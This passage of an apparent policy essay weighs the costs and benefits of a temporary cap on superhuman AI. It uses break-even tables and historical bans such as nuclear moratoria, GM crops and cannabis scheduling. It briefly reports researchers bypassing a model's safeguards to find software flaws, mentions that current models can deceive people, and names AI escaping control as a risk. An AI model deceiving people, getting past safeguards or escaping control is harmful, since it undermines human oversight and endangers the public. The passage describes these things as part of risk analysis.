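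That limit is very high. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The AI Futures Project itself compares the limit with the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but says that even 1% could be very hard to achieve while AI is improving so quickly.

The group thinks the United States could slow down for about a year before China caught up, while an international agreement could allow a delay of years or possibly decades. The group hopes to remove 35 percentage points of risk. A one-year delay would still be worthwhile for people alive today even if the group had overestimated that reduction by a factor of 40.

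Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, which can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He expects the extra time to reduce the risk greatly but gives no figure. To be worthwhile for people alive today, the delay would need to reduce the risk by at most 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points.

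The forgone benefits are therefore small under either proposal, but it is harder to tell whether such short delays would achieve enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the safety standards that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a year's delay might easily be worthwhile and still leave a terrible risk.

Much also depends on whether all the companies slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), slowing development enough to add one month lowers the risk from 75% by about two percentage points, while the deaths in that month amount to at most 0.06 points. But if only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and people get much less of the safety gain. A common rule chosen to serve the companies' joint interests would stretch development from 18 months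 to 69 and cut the risk to about 4%. To be worthwhile for people alive today, that delay of more than four years would have to remove at most 3.2 points of risk.

### Break-evens for one, five and twenty years

The table shows how many percentage points of existential risk a delay must remove, counting all lives equally. The third row uses the exchange rate of ten million years for one percentage point. The last two rows add dangers unrelated to AI, assuming that superhuman AI would end them and capped AI would not reduce them.

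| What the delay loses | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only, AI would prevent every death | 0.75 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Living people only, AI would prevent a quarter of deaths | 0.19 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Impersonal view, lost cosmic time only | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000002 |
| Impersonal view, other dangers of 0.1% a decade | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Impersonal view, other dangers of 1% a decade | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

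Any risk from the capped AI itself, or from the cap becoming permanent, raises the required reduction.

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, cares only about living people and expects AI to prevent every death should reject a 20-year cap even if it would make AI perfectly safe, because the cap would have to remove more than 10 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. On the impersonal view, with other dangers posing a 1% risk each decade, the same cap would be worthwhile if it removed just over a fifth of the risk from AI.

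## Temporary technology bans that stayed, and what they cost

The break-even figures for one-, five- and twenty-year caps hold only if the cap ends on time. Governments have restricted several other technologies provisionally, or until a condition was met, and then kept the restrictions for decades.

| Restriction | Began | Stated end condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis in the strictest US drug schedule | 1970 | Completion of studies then under way | Partly lifted in April 2026 |
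| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | None | In force, with a replacement proposed |
| California's halt on new nuclear plants | 1976 | An approved way to dispose of the waste | In force |
| European Union's halt on approving genetically modified crops | 1998 | New rules on labelling and tracing | Over since 2004, though farmers still grow almost none |

The supersonic ban is weak evidence about temporary measures because it was permanent from the start. The other three had conditions, but each condition turned out to be harder or less important to meet than its wording suggests.

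### California's wait for somewhere to put the waste

California's 1976 law lets the state approve a new nuclear plant only if the technology exists to process used fuel rods and somebody has demonstrated a way to dispose of high-level waste, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *AB 65*, a later bill to change the law. Radiation safety is a federal matter, so California defended the law on the economic grounds that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early and leave customers with the costs. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 (Sierra Daily News, *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*).

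California can't meet this condition by itself, because the federal government is responsible for disposing of the waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and work stopped around 2010. In June 2026, two members of Congress from California were still complaining that their colleagues avoided the question, according to E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026).

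The state legislature could repeal the law without waiting for Congress, and some members have tried. Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* describes a 2008 bill that would have banned nuclear plants only in areas prone to earthquakes. AB 65 would at first have repealed the law entirely, but it was narrowed to exempt only small reactors. Insurance Journal (2026) reported another attempt in March 2026, but by June the bill called only for an assessment of nuclear power by July 2027, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026). In August, the legislature passed a bill for a study.

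In *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, Penn (2026) reports that lawmakers now worry much less about waste than about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. The original reason for the law is therefore much weaker, but the law remains. New Jersey has repealed a similar condition, which its governor's office called "an outdated standard that cannot be met" (Bloomberg Government, *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*).

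California probably lost little from the halt in its first few decades. American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and the 2000s, even in the many states with no ban, because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. More recently, two reactors that Georgia completed in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Nearly every other state also lacks newer reactors, so the 1976 law may not be the reason California has none.

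### How many lives a missing reactor costs

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors had produced by the number of deaths fossil fuels would have caused per unit of electricity. They used European figures of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and about three for gas.

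Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that this estimate compares nuclear power only with fossil fuels, when countries could have spent the money on renewable energy or on wasting less electricity. The objection is fairly weak for the 1970s, when solar power was far too expensive, but strong for a decision made today. The 1.84 million figure also measures a benefit of reactors that people built, so it can't be used as an estimate of the harm from any ban.

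Kharecha and Hansen's method can still give a rough figure for California. San Diego's electricity company planned two reactors at Sundesert, near the Arizona border, and gave up in 1978 after failing to get an exemption from the new law. At 80% of full power, they would have produced about 13.3 terawatt-hours a year:

13.3 × 2.8 ≈ 37 deaths a year, if they had replaced gas

13.3 × 28.7 ≈ 380 deaths a year, if they had replaced coal

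California has relied mostly on gas, plus some coal power from neighbouring states, so the loss is probably nearer 37 deaths a year. That estimate assumes the company would have finished Sundesert, but utilities elsewhere abandoned about a hundred planned reactors for reasons unrelated to a ban. If Sundesert had a one-in-three chance of completion, the expected loss falls to about 12 deaths a year.

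The German phase-out is much easier to study because it closed working reactors that were already paid for. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months while it reviewed their safety. They never reopened, and that summer parliament voted to close all the others, the last of which stopped in April 2023. Germany had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only in 2010, so the three-month halt returned the country to an older plan and is an imperfect example of a temporary measure becoming permanent.

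Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to train a model that predicts which plants would have run if Germany's reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. Their estimate in the published 2022 version is €3–8 billion a year.

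This is the best evidence on the cost of a restriction in any of these cases, but the result depends on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and on the value placed on each death. The model also assumes that wind and solar power would have grown as much without the phase-out, so the true loss is smaller if the phase-out encouraged Germany to build more.

Supporters of the phase-out would add that it removed the danger of a serious accident. Jarvis and colleagues reply that people would have to greatly overestimate that danger for the policy to be worthwhile. The disagreement resembles the one about AI, but the worst nuclear accident would not kill everyone, so even if the phase-out was not worthwhile, we can infer little from that about whether a cap on AI is.

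### Supersonic flight and the price of fuel

In 1964 the US government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months, causing more than 1,200 sonic booms, to find out whether residents would get used to the noise. About a quarter said they couldn't live with it. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration introduced its 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land because opinion surveys showed concern about noise.

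The FAA's supersonic ban limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers couldn't get around it by building a quieter plane. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to end the ban. A year later the FAA proposed noise standards to replace it (Revell, 2026, *'Lightning speed'*). The administration wants the new noise threshold by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). NASA is testing an aircraft that flies faster than sound with only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

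The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the ban ended supersonic travel. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect, although they could anticipate it because the FAA had proposed it in 1970. Then oil prices roughly quadrupled within a year, and Concorde burned about four times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet.

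The ban on supersonic flight over land didn't apply over the Atlantic, so Concorde could fly at full speed between London and New York, one of the richest routes in the world. But only two airlines ever bought it, and British Airways' Concordes carried about 2.5 million passengers in 27 years, or fewer than 100,000 a year. If supersonic travel struggled on that route, it would probably have struggled between New York and Los Angeles too.

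There seems to be no careful estimate of what the ban on overland supersonic flight cost, but a hypothetical example gives an idea of the scale. If overland routes had carried a million passengers a year, each saving two and a half hours worth $200 an hour, the time saved would have been worth $500 million a year, before subtracting the cost of extra fuel and the harm to people on the ground. A million passengers is over ten times as many as British Airways' Concordes carried in a year. The loss would be real, but small by the standards of medicine.

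Judging supersonic flight by Concorde may still be unfair. Concorde was a 1960s design and the only supersonic airliner that passengers used regularly, and the ban on supersonic flight over land gave companies much less reason to invest in a better one. Without it, they might have developed quieter and more efficient planes decades ago, though Concorde's fuel costs don't show how likely that was.

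### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

European governments approved several genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s, then stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, declared that they would block further approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Approvals stopped without a formal ban because enough governments refused to vote for them.

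The new rules came into force in April 2004, and the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import the next month. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the halt in approvals had caused undue delay. The condition for ending the halt therefore worked, at least formally, and European livestock now eat a lot of imported GM soya.

European farmers still grow only one genetically modified (GM) crop, an insect-resistant maize that regulators approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. A 2015 EU law let member states refuse GM cultivation without showing that the crops were dangerous, and more than half did. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to ease the rules for many gene-edited plants, but not for crops that carry genes from unrelated species. The EU's earlier halt on new GM approvals met its end condition, but the restrictions that followed had much the same effect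 on cultivation.

Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European farmers were forgoing €443–929 million a year by not growing GM crops. They applied the gains per hectare reported elsewhere to the land where European farmers had the same pests and weeds. The total comes to about one or two euros a year for each person in the European Union. The estimate leaves out any benefits to shoppers or the environment, as well as the value some people place on not having GM crops nearby. It also can't include crops that companies never developed because they had no European market.

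### What delayed Golden Rice

Critics of Europe's policy usually point to a larger loss in Asia from the delay of Golden Rice. The rice has added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in countries where people eat little besides rice. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but the Philippines didn't allow farmers to plant it commercially until July 2021.

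In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked that permission, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped* reports that the court stopped commercial planting until government agencies submitted proof that the rice was safe and complied with the law. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, welcomed the decision as a recognition of their risks. But regulators in the Philippines, Australia, Canada and the United States had already judged the rice safe to eat, so it is unclear what further proof would satisfy the court.

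PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The halt may still be short.

The best-known estimate of the loss is for India. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) started from the idea that a government can sensibly postpone an irreversible decision while it waits for more information. They calculated that delaying Golden Rice for a decade made sense only if the Indian government believed the crop's harms would be at least $199 million a year. They also estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life there.

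That is about 140,000 years of life lost annually. If they were all lost by young children who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, that would be about 2,300 deaths a year. This is a terrible loss, though much smaller than the millions of deaths that campaigners sometimes attribute to opponents of the rice.

Even this figure holds only if India could have planted useful Golden Rice soon after 2000, which is doubtful. The first version made very little beta-carotene, and a much better one came only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it with local varieties. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led the work, reported that its leading candidate gave disappointing yields in field trials. Indian scientists later found that the inserted genes had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, which stunted the plant and made it less productive. The anthropologist Glenn Davis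 Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argue that these problems explain the delay better than activist opposition does.

Supporters of the rice answer that strict regulation also slowed the breeding, because every field trial needed permission, and that protesters destroyed a trial in the Philippines in 2013. Both sides are probably partly right. If half of the delay came from breeding problems that would have happened anyway, regulation and opposition would account for about 700,000 of the 1.4 million lost years.

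The benefit per person is uncertain too. In an earlier study, Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim found that Golden Rice could remove 9% to 59% of the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India, depending on how many people ate it and how much of the vitamin survived storage and cooking. Vitamin capsules and better diets would have prevented some of the same harm in the meantime.

Europe's share of the blame is harder still to establish. Its rules didn't apply in India or the Philippines, though the 1998 halt may well have made Asian governments more nervous about GM crops, and European campaigners certainly opposed Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman estimate the loss from the whole delay, not from Europe's actions, so it would be a mistake to attribute their 1.4 million lost life years to the halt.

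### A provisional drug schedule that lasted over 50 years

The United States sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. When Congress was writing the law in 1970, a senior health official, Roger Egeberg, recommended putting cannabis there "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". In his letter, which ProCon reproduces, he acknowledged "a considerable void in our knowledge of the plant". In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), available from FindLaw, the Supreme Court still described the classification as preliminary, 35 years after Congress made it.

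The same law created a commission to study the drug. Within two years, the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse (1972) recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts, but President Nixon rejected the advice. Although Egeberg had tied the drug's legal status to the completion of studies, the law did not require anyone to act once they were finished.

Later attempts to reschedule cannabis also failed. *Cannabis and the Opioid Crisis* recounts that the Drug Enforcement Administration's own judge reviewed the evidence in the 1980s and ruled in favour of rescheduling, but the agency's head overruled him. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I while most states legalised it for medical use.

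In April 2026 the Department of Justice moved some cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The change covers cannabis medicines that regulators have approved and cannabis sold under state medical licences. The rest is still in Schedule I, and a judge's decision on moving it too was pending in November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026).

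The restriction on cannabis obstructed the research that could have justified lifting it, and in this worrying respect it is the closest of the four to a cap on AI capability. For more than 50 years, American researchers could use cannabis from only one farm, at the University of Mississippi, according to *Neurogenetic and Epigenetic Aspects of Cannabinoids*. The government began to end that monopoly in 2021. British rules had similar effects. *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015) reports that only four of Britain's many hundreds of hospitals held the licence needed to keep cannabis, while all of them could keep heroin. Heroin is more dangerous, so the difference must come largely from how the law scheduled the two drugs.

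A less restrictive drug schedule wouldn't have removed every obstacle to cannabis research. Barkholtz and Naviaux (2026), in *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research*, describe their attempt to compare two cannabis compounds in people, which required permission from the Food and Drug Administration, an ethics board, the state of Wisconsin and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Producing cannabis of the required purity often costs over $100,000, much of which a researcher has to spend before applying for a grant. Moving cannabis to Schedule III would ease only some of these burdens. Companies also have less reason to pay for trials of a plant that they can't easily patent.

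Nobody seems to have estimated the toll of the lost research in lives or money, but the history of cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis that doesn't make people high, suggests it was more than trivial. In 1980, a small trial in Brazil gave cannabidiol to eight patients with epilepsy, and four of them became almost free of seizures. American regulators approved a cannabidiol medicine for rare childhood epilepsies in 2018. The drug's legal status surely caused some of that 38-year delay, but the trial's small size also made it easy to ignore.

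Since April 2026, researchers have been able to study products from state-licensed sellers without breaking federal drug law, which partly tests how much the old rules held back research. If the number of trials rises quickly, those rules were probably a major obstacle, but if it hardly changes, money and the other approvals mattered more.

### When a technology faces several obstacles at once

A restriction does harm only when people would otherwise use the technology, so the harm varies over time. California's halt on new reactors did little damage in 1985, when utilities were cancelling reactors anyway, but it could do a lot in 2035 if newer designs turn out to be cheap. An average over the 50 years would hide this difference. Someone looking only at the early years might reasonably conclude that the law was harmless and could stay.

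A ban can worsen the other obstacles a technology faces, so treating those obstacles as fixed can understate the ban's effect. Companies learn to make things cheaper by making them, and South Korea, which kept building nuclear reactors, avoided the steep rise in construction costs seen in the United States. One state's halt can't explain much of the American rise, but a worldwide halt might have caused a great deal of it. The effect of a worldwide cap on AI would be the hardest to estimate, because there would be no uncapped country for comparison.

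The harm a ban does also depends on what people use instead. Without supersonic flights, ordinary jets still crossed America in five or six hours, and vitamin A capsules reached many children who never ate Golden Rice. In Germany, coal often replaced nuclear power, so closing reactors there probably killed more people than not building them did in California.

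## Moratoria that ended, and what the record implies for AI

Scientists and governments have halted some kinds of work and then let them resume, sometimes within months. These cases suggest that a temporary cap on AI could end on time, though the long-lived restrictions on nuclear plants, supersonic flight, modified crops and cannabis give strong reason for doubt.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

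In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it could turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking researchers to stop until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

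The conference met at Asilomar, California, about seven months later. Most of the about 150 scientists there agreed that the work should continue under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued the rules in July 1976. Some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules.

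Berg's group had asked for an assessment and a set of precautions, and scientists could supply both themselves without proving that the technique was safe. Legislators proposed controls but passed none, so there was no law to repeal. Resuming the work could also be profitable. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors helped found Genentech in 1976.

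The pause probably did patients little harm. Genentech's human insulin went on sale in 1982, and people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

### Gain-of-function research, paused twice

Some virologists make viruses deadlier or more contagious to learn which natural strains might become dangerous. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it reviewed the risks. It resumed funding in December 2017, once it had a new process for vetting proposals, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

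After commissioning a 1,000-page assessment, the government's advisers finished their recommendations 18 months before the government lifted its pause on gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some virologists were ready to restart at once. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert, would have liked to see the new process working before the pause ended.

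Many people later came to suspect that a laboratory accident had started the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in May 2025, to last at least until officials revised the policy. They had 120 days to do this but missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

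The policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It turned the suspension into a standing ban on federal funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". It sets no condition for lifting the ban, though officials must review the policy at least every four years. Scientists can still get federal funding for borderline experiments after an independent review, and the ban doesn't cover private funding.

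Officials completed their review both times, but the research resumed only after the first. A pause that lasts "until there is a new policy" can therefore end in a permanent ban. Such a ban may be justified if the experiments are as dangerous as the government now believes.

### Stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue, but obtaining them usually destroys a human embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cells that scientists had already extracted. The limits lasted until March 2009, according to *Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States* (2015).

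Bush set no end condition for his limits on federal funding of embryonic stem cell research, and evidence couldn't settle the moral objection behind them. Congress twice passed bills to loosen the limits, and he vetoed both. The limits ended after voters elected a president who disagreed with him. By then, patients and celebrities had campaigned for the research for years, hoping it would lead to cures.

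American output in human embryonic stem cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level, according to a study by Furman, Murray and Stern cited in ITIF (2012). *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that elite universities and Americans with foreign partners drove the country's work after 2003. The loss to patients was probably much smaller than 35–40%, since scientists in other countries could make some of the same discoveries and most treatments were still far off.

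In 2026 NIH stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines while it reviewed their use. NIH calls the pause temporary, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., spoke of moving beyond practices that are becoming obsolete, which suggests he doesn't expect approvals to resume.

### Two AI products withdrawn for weeks

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then demanded changes, including clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI met enough of these demands to restore the service about four weeks after the block began.

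On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern, so the company didn't at first know what would end the restriction.

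Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models before their release, so some oversight continued after the controls ended.

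Both cases are weak evidence about a cap, because the governments withdrew finished products without stopping anyone from developing stronger AI. Users noticed the withdrawals immediately, and the companies could fix the specific problem in days or weeks.

### Comparing the restrictions that ended with those that lasted

| | Restrictions that ended | Restrictions that lasted | A cap on superhuman AI |
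|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Scientists, presidents and agencies | Legislatures, an agency and a bloc of governments | Probably legislatures or a treaty |
| Could anyone meet an end condition? | Usually, within a few years | Often only with help from people who had little reason to give it | Only if researchers can show that stronger AI is safe |
| Who would profit from ending it | Laboratories, biotech companies and AI companies | Few companies, at least at first | Some of the world's richest companies |
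| Were the beneficiaries visible? | Stem cell patients and AI users were | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Did work go on elsewhere? | In most cases, but not for recombinant DNA | Yes, in most cases | Not if the cap is worldwide |

Whether a moratorium ended seems to depend most on its end condition. Berg's colleagues could write their own precautions and OpenAI could rewrite its privacy notice, but California can't build a national store for nuclear waste. A cap that ends only when alignment is solved looks more like California's law. Governments could choose an easier condition, as the scientists at Asilomar did, but those scientists could recover from many possible mistakes, whereas an easy condition would prove a terrible choice if a superhuman AI escaped control.

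The best reason to expect a cap on AI to end is that AI companies would profit from ending it. Utilities had little interest in building reactors in 1985, but AI companies would want to resume immediately. The people whom more capable AI would cure would add much less pressure to end the cap, because a patient who will fall ill in 2034 doesn't know that it is delaying their treatment, while a customer who loses a chatbot can complain the same day.

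In these cases, whether work continued elsewhere is a poor guide to how long a restriction lasted. Researchers everywhere observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, and it ended within a year. Farmers outside Europe have grown genetically modified crops for decades, but Europe's farmers still grow almost none.

### Why these cases can't give a base rate

The restrictions discussed here are a biased sample, so the share that lasted is not a sound estimate of the chance that a cap becomes entrenched. Writers on temporary bans look for striking examples, and a search among restrictions still in force turns up too many long ones, since short ones are more likely to have ended.

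Suppose governments impose ten temporary restrictions every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts 50 years. Only 10% of the restrictions imposed are long, but at any given time nine short ones and 50 long ones are in force, so about 85% of the restrictions in force are long.

A better estimate would track what happened to every restriction that governments called temporary in a given period. Some cases would still be hard to classify. The pause on gain-of-function funding, for example, could count as one that ended in 2017 or as the start of a permanent ban.

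### How a pause could harden

Bostrom describes how leaders might keep putting off a launch they sincerely intend to make. He compares them to someone who wants to swim but balks at entering cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, they think "not today".

A change of leaders could have a similar effect even if each leader is consistent. People in power are rarely very old or very ill, so they may be better off waiting for a safer launch. By the time they would want to launch, a new group with its own reasons to wait may have replaced them.

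Bostrom's basic formula gives some idea of how long this could go on, though he doesn't calculate it himself. Suppose 50-year-olds always make the decision, each with a 0.3% yearly risk of dying, and the chance of catastrophe starts at 50%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they would wait about 30 years, compared with 9.4 for the average person in his model. If it removes only 1% a year, the average person would launch at once and the 50-year-olds would wait about a century. The delay could be extremely long, but it would end if safety kept improving.

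Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The second gain-of-function suspension fits this view fairly well because it followed a pandemic that had made many people distrust the research.

### Bostrom's three kinds of pause

Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent when a leading company pauses and uses up its lead, because the pause ends once competitors catch up. A moratorium by one government could last longer. The risk of permanence is greatest with an international ban, since tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. Plan A and the treaty from Scher and colleagues are both international, though he thinks a short agreement would be less likely to become permanent. For example, the United States and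 China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

His ranking is plausible, but the cases here don't support it much. Researchers couldn't escape the recombinant DNA moratorium by moving elsewhere, yet it ended quickly, while California's halt has lasted 50 years even though most other states allow reactors. However, none of these restrictions had a worldwide inspectorate, and officials whose jobs depend on enforcing a ban may be reluctant to end it.

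### Why a cap might collapse instead

The opposite worry is that a cap would end too soon. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing. Some of Plan A's authors also worry that the deal would collapse early, and one gives it only about even odds of lasting ten years.

Military pressure makes a moratorium on AI more likely to collapse than the restrictions that lasted on other technologies. Many generals might expect superhuman AI to decide a war, which none expected of genetically modified maize, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The convention is still in force, so a ban can remain law for decades even while a major power violates it.

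The same cap could collapse or become entrenched. It might be most fragile in its first few years, when companies still have the staff and chips to resume quickly. If it survived that period, the pressure to break it would have proved weaker than people expected, and they should then worry more that it would never end.

### A five-year cap that might last fifty

Suppose a cap has a 90% chance of ending after five years, as planned, and a 10% chance of lasting 50. Its expected length is:

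0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 years

The 10% figure is only illustrative, but it nearly doubles the expected delay. The table shows how this could change the conclusion for people alive today. It makes the harshest assumption, that superhuman AI would prevent every death and capped AI would prevent none, and also assumes that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| | Certain to end after 5 years | 10% chance of lasting 50 years |
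|---|---|---|
| Expected length | 5 years | 9.5 years |
| Break-even risk reduction | 3.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Risk removed, if AI risk starts at 10% | 4.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Risk removed, if AI risk starts at 20% | 8.2 points | 9.4 points |

If the risk starts at 10%, the cap is barely worthwhile when it is certain to end on time and clearly not worthwhile when it might last 50 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the cap is worthwhile either way. It is also worthwhile in every case if AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, because the cap then has to reduce the risk by only 1.8 percentage points to break even, even with the chance that it lasts 50 years. On the impersonal view, the extra years matter much less unless dangers unrelated to AI are large, and even a 50-year cap is far less serious than permanent relinquishment, which could be an existential catastrophe.

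The problem remains even if a cap is likely to collapse early. Suppose the cap has a 50% chance of collapsing after two years, a 40% chance of ending after five and a 10% chance of lasting 50. Its expected length is eight years, and the 10% chance of lasting 50 years accounts for five of them. If AI risk starts at 10%, the cap would remove about 3.6 percentage points of risk on average, but it would need to remove six.
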